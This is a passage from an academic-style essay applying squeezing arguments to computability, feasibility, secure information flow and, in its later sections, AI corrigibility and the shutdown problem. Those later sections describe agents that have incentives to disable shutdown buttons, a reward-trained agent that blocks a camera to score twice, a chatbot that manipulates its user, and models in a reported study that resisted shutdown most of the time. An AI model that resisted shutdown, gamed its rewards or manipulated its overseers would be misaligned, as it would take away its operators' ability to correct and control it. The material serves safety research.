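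Logicians had come close to such an error before. For a while, people thought that the primitive recursive functions were all the computable ones. Thoralf Skolem had introduced these functions in 1923, and they do without the open-ended search. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann found a computable function that is not primitive recursive. Comparing Skolem's definition with a very different one would not necessarily have exposed the mistake. Programs in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts also compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, so the two definitions agree on a class that is too small.

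Turing's argument is stronger because he analysed what a person can do when calculating. He argued that such a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols and observe only a limited number at once. These limits give a reason to think his definition leaves out nothing computable, as a wide condition requires. Similarly, if several definitions of corrigibility proved equivalent, that would be encouraging, but it would not show that every corrigible system meets them.

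### Feasible computation and polynomial time

Effective computability places no limit on time or memory, but people who use computers also want to know what is feasible, or computable in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts two methods from arithmetic. Euclid's method uses repeated division to check whether two numbers have a common factor. For numbers of up to 60 binary digits, it needs at most about 90 divisions. Trial division in its simplest form looks for a number's factors by trying every smaller number. For a number of that length, this can take about 10¹⁸ divisions, which is more than the age of the universe in seconds.

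The Cobham–Edmonds thesis identifies feasible computation with polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most c·nᵏ steps on inputs of length n, where c and k are fixed numbers. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each suggested the idea in 1965. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) point out in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* that neither claimed feasible computation *must* be polynomial.

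Polynomial time and feasibility can fit poorly. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, yet it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length 10. An algorithm that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps runs in exponential time, yet it needs about one step for an input of length 100 and fewer than half a billion for an input of length 200,000. It eventually becomes the slower of the two when n passes about 16.6 million, where both need around 10⁷²² steps. Polynomial time is therefore neither clearly sufficient nor clearly necessary for feasibility, so a squeezing argument can't use it as either bound.

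Ladha and colleagues think that high powers matter little in practice. Some problems in P require around n¹⁰⁰ steps, but mathematicians construct them to be slow. When someone finds a polynomial algorithm for a useful problem, others usually speed it up. A 1982 method for factoring polynomials took about n⁸ steps in the worst case, and later work has brought this down to about n³. This is a good reason for computer scientists to work with P, but a squeezing argument would need every problem in P to be feasible, including the contrived ones.

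A lower limit, such as n², would not fit the way feasible computations seem to combine. If two procedures are feasible, it seems feasible to run one of them at every step of the other. Polynomial time allows this, but a limit of n² does not, because the combination may take n⁴ steps. Repeating the move raises the limit to n⁸, and after six rounds in all it is n¹²⁸. The philosopher Michael Dummett raised a similar problem about feasible numbers, since n + 1 seems to be feasible whenever n is, yet not every number is feasible. So feasibility does have the gradual series of cases that Smith could not find for effective computability.

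### A squeeze for a different question

In 2016 the philosopher Walter Dean, Kurokawa's co-author, sketched an adaptation of Kreisel's squeezing argument for Church's thesis. It concerns which operations a model of computation may treat as single steps if its counts of time and memory are to reflect practical difficulty. That question comes before the claim that feasible computation is polynomial-time computation, which the argument does not try to prove.

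What counts as one step greatly affects which problems a machine can solve quickly. Suppose a machine can multiply numbers of any length in one step. If it starts with 2 and squares the result 30 times, it produces a number with more than a billion binary digits in 30 steps. If it can also add such numbers in one step, it can solve in polynomial time every problem that an ordinary machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Many of these problems appear to take ordinary machines exponential time.

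Dean's sketch uses a class of machines that Robin Gandy defined in 1980 to cover discrete mechanical devices in general. Each region of a Gandy machine changes in a way that depends only on its immediate surroundings, but many separate regions can change at once. Dean suspects that these machines are too powerful for their step counts to be a fair measure of time, because they can multiply two n-digit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n. A model can capture everything computable and still give misleading counts of how long a computation takes.

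### Whether polynomial time is an explication

Ladha and colleagues ask whether the Cobham–Edmonds thesis is a good explication of feasibility, and whether anyone could argue for it as convincingly as Turing argued for his own thesis. They adapt three arguments for Church's thesis. In their version of Turing's argument, the person calculating has only a feasible amount of paper and time. The result is a Turing machine with a feasible time limit, but the argument doesn't show that this limit is polynomial.

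Their version of Gandy's argument has a similar gap. If a device takes f(n) steps, a Turing machine can simulate it in about f(n)² steps, so they have to assume that squaring a feasible number of steps gives a feasible number, the same kind of assumption that led from n² to n¹²⁸. The third argument, from Saul Kripke, treats computation as a form of deduction. A feasible version would need a formal theory of feasible proof, but the existing arguments for the leading candidate already assume that feasible means polynomial.

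They believe that any such argument must fail, and their main example is randomness. In this example, the person calculating may toss coins and make occasional errors. The corresponding class is BPP, which contains the problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Every problem in P is in BPP, but whether every problem in BPP is in P was still an open problem when they wrote in July 2026. They argue that a proof precise enough to single out P would also settle this problem, because it would show whether coin tosses make more problems feasible.

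This seems too strong. One could define a notion of feasibility without coin flips and another with them, and show that the first coincides with P and the second with BPP, without learning whether P and BPP are the same. The argument does work against a single notion of feasibility that already allows coin flips. If everything in BPP is feasible, then a proof that everything feasible is in P would also prove that P and BPP are equal. To avoid this, one has to decide at the start whether feasible computations can use coin flips, just as Smith has to set aside infinitely fast machines.

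Even if we decided whether to allow coin flips, feasibility would still be a matter of degree. Effective computability is defined without regard to practical limits, so its wide condition can rely on the difference between finite and infinite. Feasibility depends on practical limits, which vary with the machine, the length of the input and how long people are willing to wait. In property testing, which studies how much one can learn from small samples of data, even reading the whole input counts as infeasible. An alignment property that came in degrees could be hard to squeeze for the same reason.

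Choosing a particular computer, an input length and a maximum of 10¹⁵ steps would remove the vagueness, but only by stipulation. Polynomial time is a more useful choice because it gives the same class of problems, P, on a wide range of machines. Ladha and colleagues conclude that P may be the right explication of feasibility, but that nobody can currently show it must be.

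## Secure information flow: a safety property with a sound and complete test

When secret and public users share a computer, security engineers want nothing to leak from the secret users to the public ones. Unlike feasibility, this property does not come in degrees. An intelligence analyst, for example, may handle secret and public files on one desktop machine because two machines cost more. The hard part is preventing covert channels, which are information flows the designers never intended. If the machine refuses a file name because a secret file already has it, the person who typed the name learns something about the secret files.

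Early security models consisted of access rules, such as a ban on reading files above one's clearance. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, points out that the best-known model never defined "observe" and "alter". One could therefore obey its rules and still defeat their purpose by swapping the meanings of the two words. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer instead defined security by what users can see, without mentioning any mechanism.

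### Deleting the secret user's actions

Their definition, which they called noninterference, applies to a simple deterministic machine with a set of states and a fixed starting state. Each action belongs to a particular user. The current state and the action together determine the next state and the output that user receives. A history is a finite sequence of actions.

With one secret and one public user, noninterference requires the following of every history. Delete all the secret user's actions and run the machine on what is left. The public user's next action must then return the same output as it would have returned after the full history. In Rushby's notation,

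test(α, a) = test(purge(α), a)

for every history α and every public action a. Here purge(α) is α without the secret actions, and test(α, a) is the output that a returns after α. The condition runs in one direction only, so the public user may still affect what the secret user sees.

One example is a machine whose state is a single bit, which starts at 0. The secret user has one action, "flip", which changes the bit. The public user has one action, "read". In the secure version, "read" always returns 0. In the leaking version, "read" returns the bit, so it returns 1 after one "flip" but 0 if we delete that "flip". A public user who knows how the leaking machine works can therefore tell whether the secret user has flipped the bit an odd number of times.

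One history is enough to show that the leaking machine leaks. Showing that the other machine is secure is harder, because even a one-bit machine has infinitely many histories.

### Checking single steps

Goguen and Meseguer's solution, known as unwinding, is to sort the machine's states into groups. States in the same group are supposed to look alike to the public user. Any grouping will do if it meets three conditions:

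- **Output consistency.** If two states look alike, each public action returns the same output in both.
- **Step consistency.** If two states look alike, they still look alike after the same action in both, whoever takes it.
- **Local respect.** A secret action always leads to a state that looks like the one before it.

The secure one-bit machine meets all three conditions when both states are in one group, because "read" returns 0 in either state and no action can lead out of the group. No grouping works for the leaking machine. "Read" returns different outputs in the two states, so output consistency requires them to be in different groups. But "flip" leads from one state to the other, so local respect requires them to be in the same group.

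Step consistency matters when a leak takes longer to appear. Suppose the machine has a secret bit, which "flip" changes, and a public bit, which "read" returns. The public user also has an action, "copy", that copies the secret bit into the public one. If we group the states by their public bit, output consistency and local respect both hold. Step consistency fails, because two states that differ only in the secret bit are in the same group, but "copy" sends them to different groups. The machine does leak, since with both bits starting at 0, "flip, copy, read" ends with output 1, while "copy, read" ends with output 0.

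Rushby proves by induction on the length of the history that these checks cover every history. In the proof, two copies of the machine start in the same state. One goes through the full history and the other skips the secret actions. When the public user acts, both copies take the action, and by step consistency they still look alike to the public user. When the secret user acts, only the first copy moves, and by local respect it looks the same to the public user as before. The copies therefore look alike at the end, and by output consistency the public user's next action returns the same output in both.

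He also proved the converse, that every secure machine has a suitable grouping. Two reachable states belong to the same group if no sequence of future actions would lead to different outputs for the public user. Output consistency and step consistency follow directly from this definition. Local respect follows from security, because two histories that differ by one secret action become identical once we delete all the secret actions.

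For a machine with finitely many states, a program can determine which case holds. Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues (2013), in *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference*, give an algorithm that groups states only when local respect or step consistency requires it, and then checks the outputs. If two states in one group give different outputs, the algorithm works backwards to a pair of histories that exposes the leak. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the machine.

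Rushby's theorems can be arranged as a squeezing argument, though he does not present them as one. The narrow condition is that a suitable grouping exists, and the wide condition is noninterference. If a suitable grouping exists, nothing the secret user does can affect the public user's outputs. If noninterference fails, the public user can tell apart two histories that differ only in secret actions, which anyone would call a leak, even if a harmless one. Rushby's converse closes the argument by showing that noninterference implies a suitable grouping exists. It plays the role of Gödel's completeness theorem but is much easier to prove, because one can define the grouping by the outputs that have to match.

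The informal notion has to be made more precise before the squeeze applies. Suppose a machine starts with a password in its memory and shows it to any public user who asks. It satisfies noninterference, because there is no secret action to delete. The squeeze therefore covers only leaks of what secret users *do*. For noninterference to rule out leaking the password, the model has to include a secret user who types it in.

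### When information may pass through an intermediary

Many systems have to let some secret information out, but only by an approved route. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages, which arrive in plain text on its Red side and leave for the network from its Black side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a bypass because the network has to read it. The policy lets information flow from Red to the encryption unit and the bypass, and from them to Black, but not directly from Red to Black.

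Noninterference is too strict for this policy. If we delete everything Red does, Black has nothing to send, so any working device would count as insecure. Permitting Red to send directly to Black would be too lax, because Red could then send plain text.

In 1987 Thomas Haigh and William Young proposed deleting fewer actions. Their definition keeps an action if news of it could have reached the observer through a chain of later actions, each by someone allowed to hear from the person before. Suppose a secret user H may inform a downgrader D, who decides what to release to a public user L. In the history "H acts, D acts, H acts", L may learn of H's first action because D acted after it, so only H's last action is deleted before the comparison.

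Rushby adapted the unwinding conditions to this definition by weakening step consistency. Two states that look alike to an observer before an action now have to look alike afterward only if they also looked alike to whoever took the action. For example, suppose an intermediary adds two secret registers and stores the sum where the observer can read it. Two states with different values in those registers may look alike to the observer before the addition and different after it. The weaker condition allows this because the intermediary could already see the difference.

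A proof-checking program verified Rushby's theorem that the adapted conditions are sufficient for security in Haigh and Young's sense. Rushby had reason to be careful, because Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of such policies was mistaken, and he thought Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was probably either false or very limited. He believed his theorem was the strongest possible, but he didn't prove that the conditions are also necessary for policies with intermediaries. Nor could a machine-checked proof show whether the definition of security was right.

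In 2007 Ron van der Meyden argued that it was wrong, in a paper called "What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?" His counterexample, which van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, sets out in full, has two secret users, H1 and H2. H1 may inform only the downgrader D1, and H2 may inform only the downgrader D2. Both downgraders may inform the public user L. Compare two histories:

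- H1 acts, H2 acts, D1 acts, D2 acts.
- H2 acts, H1 acts, D1 acts, D2 acts.

Haigh and Young's definition deletes nothing from either history, so it lets L learn which secret user acted first. But D1 knows only that H1 acted, and D2 knows only that H2 acted. Even if these downgraders, who are L's only permitted sources, pooled everything they had seen, they could not work out the order.

Van der Meyden proposed several stricter definitions. One of them, TA-security, gives each user an imaginary record of everything the user may know. When a user acts, everyone who may hear from that user adds the action and a copy of that user's record to their own record. A machine is TA-secure if, whenever two histories leave a user with the same record, the user observes the same thing after both. In the example, L receives D1's record, which contains only H1's action, and then D2's record, which contains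 only H2's. L's record is the same whether H1 or H2 acted first, so a machine that shows L the order of their actions is not TA-secure.

Van der Meyden (2015) reports that Rushby's adapted conditions are sound and complete for TA-security. Van der Meyden's lecture slides, *Applications to Security*, add that the grouping may have to be of the states of an "unfolded" machine, which behaves exactly like the original but also stores its whole history. This is because a TA-secure machine may have no suitable grouping of its original states.

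### A squeeze, or a definition chosen to fit its test?

The order of events gives reason to suspect that the definition was fitted to the test. Rushby published the test in 1992 without a proof that every secure machine passes it. Fifteen years later, van der Meyden changed the definition of "secure", which made that proof possible. Any test is sound and complete for the property of passing that test, so completeness alone doesn't show that a definition is right. Van der Meyden acknowledged in 2008 that he had justified his definitions mainly by their better fit with existing proof methods and applications.

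Having a complete test is not a reason to prefer TA-security to Haigh and Young's older definition, because Eggert and colleagues found a different set of unwinding conditions that is sound and complete for the older one.

On the other hand, the case against the old definition rests on the example of L learning the order, which people can judge for themselves without referring to any test. Rushby's conditions imply TA-security, so they also rule out the machine in that example, although he devised them long before van der Meyden described it. So the test was stricter than the definition it was meant for, and it correctly excluded a machine that the definition allowed.

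How somebody came upon a definition doesn't matter to a squeezing argument if the argument's informal premises are convincing without reference to the test. For TA-security, the premise about the wide condition is convincing. Eggert and colleagues prove that every machine that isn't TA-secure leaks in one of two ways. An observer can either detect an action although no permitted chain could have carried news of it, or tell the order of two actions although nobody who could have passed on the order was allowed to hear about both. It is hard to deny that either is a leak, though the second is a leak only if the users have no shared clock. If D1 and D2 could timestamp their reports, L could legitimately work out the order from the timestamps.

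The premise about the narrow condition is more doubtful. Eggert and colleagues describe a TA-secure machine in which the downgrader's screen always shows 0, yet after the downgrader acts, L learns whether H acted. The downgrader has released a secret it never saw. This is acceptable if the intermediary is like van der Meyden's example of someone who forwards an email attachment unopened, but not if it is supposed to be a censor.

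To handle censors, van der Meyden defined TO-security, under which people can pass on only what they have observed. But no algorithm can decide whether a finite machine is TO-secure, so TO-security has no sound and complete system of machine-checkable proofs. If it had one, a program could decide the question by searching for a proof of security while also searching for a pair of histories that reveals a leak, because one of the searches would always succeed.

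Van der Meyden also tried to support his definitions independently of proof methods. He started from the idea that whatever a user knows about others should follow from the pooled knowledge of those allowed to inform that user. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a secret user whom two public users may inform can see which of them acted first, though the two could not work it out by pooling what they saw. He therefore counted the order of the informants' own actions as part of their pooled knowledge. With this and some further adjustments, he proved that TA-security and TO-security satisfy the condition as long as the policy contains no loops.

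This is better evidence for TO-security than for TA-security. The TO-security version pools what the informants have observed, while the TA-security version pools what they were *permitted* to know, as measured by the same imaginary records that define TA-security. The original worry also applies a little here, since he adjusted the notion of pooled knowledge until the theorems held.

On balance, TA-security looks like a successful squeeze of a sharpened notion, on which intermediaries may pass on anything they are allowed to know. Someone who wants intermediaries to act as censors has a different notion in mind, and the theorem doesn't show that they are mistaken. All these definitions agree when a policy is transitive, meaning that A may inform C directly whenever A may inform B and B may inform C, so no intermediary is needed.

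### What made the property tractable

Both sides in these disputes accepted the same kind of counterexample, a pair of histories that should look the same to some user but don't. They could disagree about which pairs should look the same, but once they had settled that, whether the machine leaked was a matter of fact. Manipulation doesn't yet have an agreed kind of counterexample, since the formula that Soares and colleagues considered also covers innocent actions.

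The researchers also agreed on what a machine is, and some of their results depend on that definition. *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, by Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang, extends TA-security to machines in which the current state and the action do not determine the next state, and it arrives at several definitions instead of one. Modellers can often avoid this problem by adding a user who makes the undetermined choices, but they then have to decide whom that user may inform.

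A similar split occurs when the policy changes over time, for example when an organisation promotes someone or withdraws a permission. Eggert and van der Meyden (2016), in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, show that TA-security then has two natural extensions, one giving priority to what the policy permits and the other to what it forbids. The two agree exactly when the policy meets a condition on what each user knows about the policy currently in force.

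## Incentives to interfere with a shutdown button: a completeness theorem about diagrams

An AI agent may have a reason to disable its shutdown button even if its programmers never mentioned the button to it. Whether it does depends on what its actions can affect and what it is rewarded for. AI researchers draw these dependencies in a standard kind of diagram, and they have proved that a test for one kind of incentive is sound and complete.

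### Diagrams and the models that fit them

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the utilities it tries to maximise, and any other relevant variables. An arrow into a decision means the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before deciding. Any other arrow means the first variable may directly affect the second. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow starts at a utility node.

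A simple diagram for the shutdown button has four variables:

- D: the agent leaves the button alone or disables it.
- H: the human presses the button or doesn't.
- X: the agent keeps running or stops.
- U: the agent's utility.

Arrows run from D to X, from H to X, and from X to U.

The diagram contains no numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds them using a structural causal influence model. For every variable except the decision, the model has a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a random input of its own. The model also gives the probabilities of the random inputs. The agent's policy sets the decision, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected utility. Many models fit the same diagram, because an arrow allows an effect without requiring one.

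In one model of the shutdown diagram, the human presses the button with probability 0.4, and the agent earns 1 if it runs and 0 if it stops. Leaving the button alone gives an expected utility of 0.6. Disabling it gives 1, so the optimal policy is to disable it.

### What counts as an incentive

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. Suppose the agent makes its optimal decision, but X takes the value it would have had after some other decision, d. Everything else follows from the decision the agent really made. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this changes its expected utility, whichever optimal policy it follows. In symbols,

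E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where o is what the agent observes and U(X_d) is its utility in the thought experiment.

In the shutdown model, let d be the decision to leave the button alone. The agent disables the button, but we suppose that it still stops as often as it would under d. Its expected utility then falls from 1 to 0.6, so it has an incentive on X. It has no incentive on H, because its decision doesn't affect whether the human presses. If the agent could talk to the human first, the diagram would need an arrow from D to H, and the agent might then have an incentive to talk the human out of pressing.

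### The path criterion

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to a utility. "Admits" means that at least one model of the diagram has the incentive.

One half of the proof shows that without such a path, the incentive is absent from every model. If no path leads from D to X, X has the same value whichever d we imagine. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X doesn't change the agent's utility. Either way, the thought experiment doesn't change the expected utility.

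For the other half, suppose there is a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1 and earns 1. If X instead had the value it takes when the decision is 0, the agent would earn 0, so the incentive exists in this model. In the shutdown diagram, the model corresponds to a human who always presses the button, so the agent keeps running only if it disables the button.

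### A squeeze on diagrams

One can arrange Everitt and colleagues' result as a squeezing argument, although they don't compare it with the completeness theorem for logic. The informal notion applies to diagrams with one variable marked as X. It is that the diagram's arrows alone guarantee that the agent has nothing to gain by controlling X, whatever functions and probabilities one adds, just as a sentence's form can make it true in every structure. The narrow condition is that no path leads from the decision through X to a utility. The wide condition is that no model of the diagram has an instrumental control incentive on X.

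The narrow condition is clearly sufficient, since an agent can't benefit from controlling X if it can't affect X or if X doesn't affect its reward. The argument for the wide condition is that a model with the incentive is a countermodel, because controlling X makes a difference to the agent in that model.

Someone might doubt that the formal definition of an incentive is right for every model. As in Smith's use of the natural numbers, we can address this doubt by weakening the wide condition, requiring only that none of the copying models used in the proof has the incentive. In these models the agent earns 1 if it pushes X one way and 0 if it pushes it the other way, and it is hard to deny that this is an incentive. The second half of the proof still completes the argument, because every diagram with a path has a copying model.

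This closing theorem takes only a few lines to prove, and a program can check any finite diagram for a path, so the squeeze is modest. It settles which diagrams rule out an incentive, but people who worry about shutdown buttons usually want to know whether a particular agent has one. An agent may lack an incentive that its diagram admits, just as "Somebody admires everybody" may be true of a particular group of people even though it is not valid.

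The same path criterion also fits a different notion, intention, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. A coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist if it were sure to stay on anyway. The paper proves that a diagram admits an intention to cause an outcome exactly when a path leads from the decision through that outcome to a utility. Incentives and intentions are therefore possible in the same diagrams, much as four interpretations of Aristotle's syllogisms agree about his original language, but a particular agent's incentives and intentions can differ.

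### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Suppose the agent in the shutdown example also earns 1 when it stops. Both decisions now give an expected utility of 1, as does the thought experiment. The incentive is gone, but the path from D through X to U remains.

This is a simple case of utility indifference, which Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed for an AI whose goals its makers don't fully understand. In his scenario, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. Ordinarily the AI would have a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong's method changes its utility in the worlds where a chosen event happens, such as a measurement that triggers the explosives:

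new utility = old utility − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

E₁ and E₀ are sets of worlds with the same history up to the event. The event happens in E₁ but not in E₀, and U gives the average utility of each set. In the shutdown example, stopping originally has utility 0, so its new utility is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. Armstrong proves that, until the event, the agent's decisions don't depend on how likely the event is. The makers need access to the AI's utility function, but they don't need to know what the AI values.

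The agent's reward for stopping has to be set correctly. Call this reward c, so that leaving the button alone gives an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.4c. If c is below 1 and disabling the button carries no penalty, the agent disables it. If c is above 1, the agent does better by making sure someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results and warn that an agent whose reward for stopping is too high might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press the button.

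Now suppose that disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, which requires another arrow from D to U. Disabling the button then gives a utility of 0.9, so the agent does it only if c is below 0.75. At c = 0.9, the agent leaves the button alone and has an expected utility of 0.96. But it still has an instrumental control incentive on X, because its expected utility would be 1 if it could keep running without losing the 0.1. It has no intention concerning X under Ward and colleagues' definition. An instrumental control incentive therefore doesn't mean that the agent will interfere, or even that interfering would raise its expected utility overall.

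Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that the agent leaves the button alone. When c = 1 and disabling the button carries no penalty, disabling it and leaving it alone are both optimal, so the agent has no reason to prefer the action its programmers want.

Designers can also remove the path. Everitt and colleagues consider an algorithm that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the algorithm may gain by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. No path then leads through the changed opinions, so the incentive disappears whatever the numbers are. But the effect may return if the designers train the model on people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed.

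The path through shutdown is harder to cut, because an agent that stops usually can't finish its task. Most useful agents would therefore fail the narrow condition, even if carefully chosen rewards had removed their incentive to interfere.

### Repeated decisions and mistaken diagrams

The theorem covers a single decision. One can treat the choice of a whole policy as that decision, or fix how the agent will act later and analyse its current choice. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) analyses each action separately in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. An ordinary agent has control incentives on the current and all later states and rewards. The paper's method trains the agent only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. By the path criterion, this removes the incentives on later states and rewards.

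In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent moves blocks in a grid in view of a camera. The developers want it to score with one block, but ordinary training teaches it to block the camera and score twice. Their method prevents this, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. They also caution that removing the incentive for a plan doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will never carry it out.

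Researchers have extended completeness to diagrams with several decisions for a different property, the value of information, which is how much an agent gains by observing a variable. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves the first such result. It applies only when one can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules the agent followed earlier, and it doesn't cover observations of the agent's own past decisions.

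Forgetful agents are harder to analyse. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which an agent sees a coin toss, makes one decision, and later has to name the result. By then it has forgotten the toss and can see only its first decision. The agent is always right if that decision recorded the result, but without such a record it is right half the time. The paper shows that one condition in a leading criterion for such cases is necessary, but leaves open whether the whole criterion is complete.

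Even a complete criterion can give the wrong answer if the diagram is wrong. *Discovering Agents* (2022) considers a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" evaluates them. If the diagram shows only the critic as an agent, no path leads from its decision through the state of the world to its utility. By the criterion, there is then no incentive to influence the world, although the system as a whole plainly tries to. The correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent theorem doesn't apply to it.

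Observing the system may not reveal a mistake in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues describe two diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy, though only one has an arrow from X to the utility. They note that developers often know the right arrows anyway, having designed the agent and its objective.

### Which parts of corrigibility this covers

An agent with no incentive on shutdown gains nothing by preventing it. This comes closest to the first of Soares and colleagues' four criteria, that a corrigible agent tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off. But a corrigible agent must also stop when told to. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, and they suggest that a shutdown button should have one. They prove a complete graphical criterion for this too, but it shows only whether a diagram allows the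 incentive. A diagram can rule out a bad incentive but can't guarantee a good one, because every diagram has a model in which all utilities are constant and any policy is optimal, including one that ignores the button.

The second criterion forbids attempts to manipulate or deceive the programmers. The theorem covers this only where the agent would gain through a variable in the diagram, such as the human's instruction. It doesn't cover side effects. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that is indifferent to the shutdown instruction but does better at its ordinary task if it manipulates its operator. It manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. As a result, the operator sometimes fails to request a shutdown they would have wanted, and is worse off on average than if the agent had shut down.

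The third criterion, repairing safety measures, can even require an incentive. If developers reward an agent for keeping its button working, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the button, just as it would if they rewarded it for breaking it. The definition doesn't distinguish the two incentives. "No incentive on the button" is therefore not a necessary condition for corrigibility, so a squeezing argument can't use it as the wide condition.

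The fourth criterion is that the agent preserves people's ability to correct it, including when it builds other agents. Carey and Everitt note that utility indifference doesn't guarantee this. Before the instruction arrives, an indifferent agent plans as if nobody will ask it to shut down, so it has no reason to make sure its subagents would stop. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a variant called causal indifference, in which the agent plans for both instructions while ignoring its own influence on which one arrives. This gives it a reason to build subagents that stop when told, but no reason to keep the human properly informed.

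## Corrigibility defined by behaviour: the shutdown problem

An agent with no incentive to interfere with its shutdown button may still ignore the button, or manipulate its operator as a side effect of something else. Carey and Everitt rule this out with a definition based on what the agent does and how people fare as a result, rather than on the agent's incentives. Their definition is the closest in the literature to a narrow condition for corrigibility.

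### The chatbot and its user

In what Carey and Everitt call a shutdown problem, an AI system makes one decision before a human can ask it to shut down and another afterwards. They describe it with a structural causal influence model, in which a path of arrows leads through five variables in this order:

- D₁: what the system does before the request, including anything that might influence it.
- H: the human's request. H = 0 is a request to shut down.
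- D₂: how the system responds.
- S: whether the system shuts down. S = 0 means that it has stopped, along with any subagents it has built.
- U: the human's utility.

Here U is the human's utility, not the agent's as in the incentive diagrams. Keeping D₂ separate from S allows for a system that tries to stop but can't, because it has already built subagents that won't stop. One can also treat each moment of a longer interaction as its own shutdown problem, with everything the system has done so far as D₁.

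In the example, developers have trained a chatbot to keep a user talking. A fair coin determines whether the user values the conversation. The chatbot first either respects or manipulates the user. A respected user asks it to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for them, while a manipulated user asks it to stop exactly when they value the conversation. The chatbot then stops or keeps running. Stopping gives the user a utility of 0. Running gives 1 if the user values the conversation and −1 if not.

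A chatbot that respects the user and obeys the request gives the user an expected utility of 1/2. Half the time the user enjoys the conversation and gets 1, and the other half they end it and get 0.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Let U₀ be the utility the human would get if the system shut down, and let i be the information available to the human when making the request. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

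- **Obedience.** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance.** With probability 1, if E[U | i] < E[U₀ | i], then H = 0.
- **Caution.** E[U₀] ≥ 0.

A system is obedient if it is certain to shut down when asked. The "do" means that we set the request ourselves, whether or not this human would ever have made it. A system that would ignore a shutdown request is therefore disobedient even if its user never makes one. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, which covers only the requests that people actually make. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests AI agents in a way similar to the stronger version, by replaying records of earlier tasks and checking how the agents respond to shutdown requests at different points.

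It isn't always clear what counts as disobeying. In a 2026 study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that the way to comply was to keep requesting the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. Obedience requires certainty, so even 2% is a failure, but some of these models may have misunderstood what to do rather than refused to do it.

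A human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever they would do better with it, given what they know. The system has to ensure that the human is vigilant. Unnecessary requests are allowed, so someone who always asks for shutdown is vigilant.

Caution can rule out a system that is willing to obey shutdown requests but has made shutdown harmful. Suppose a system takes over a hospital's records and destroys the paper copies, so that shutting it down gives a utility of −10 and leaving it running gives −5. A vigilant human has no need to request shutdown, even though the system may be willing to obey. Caution rules this out because E[U₀], the expected utility of shutdown, is negative. Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without loss, but their formula only concerns the average. A system whose shutdown gives 10 half the time and −8 the other half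 would still pass.

They prove that if a policy is shutdown instructable, the human's expected utility is at least 0. The proof considers every situation the human might be in. If the human would do better with shutdown, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient system complies, so the human gets exactly what shutdown gives. In every other situation, the human does at least as well with the system's actual behaviour as with shutdown. Averaging over all the situations gives

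E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0,

where the second inequality is caution.

This theorem connects shutdown instructability with benefit to the human, not with corrigibility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that neither benefit to the human nor corrigibility implies the other. Using shutdown instructability as a narrow condition therefore still requires an informal argument that whatever meets it is corrigible.

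### Stopping at the right time without listening

A system could also stop at the right times by working out what the human wants. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if the system shuts down whenever the human would do better with shutdown. The condition is the same as vigilance, except that it ends with "S = 0" instead of "H = 0", so it doesn't depend on what the human asks for.

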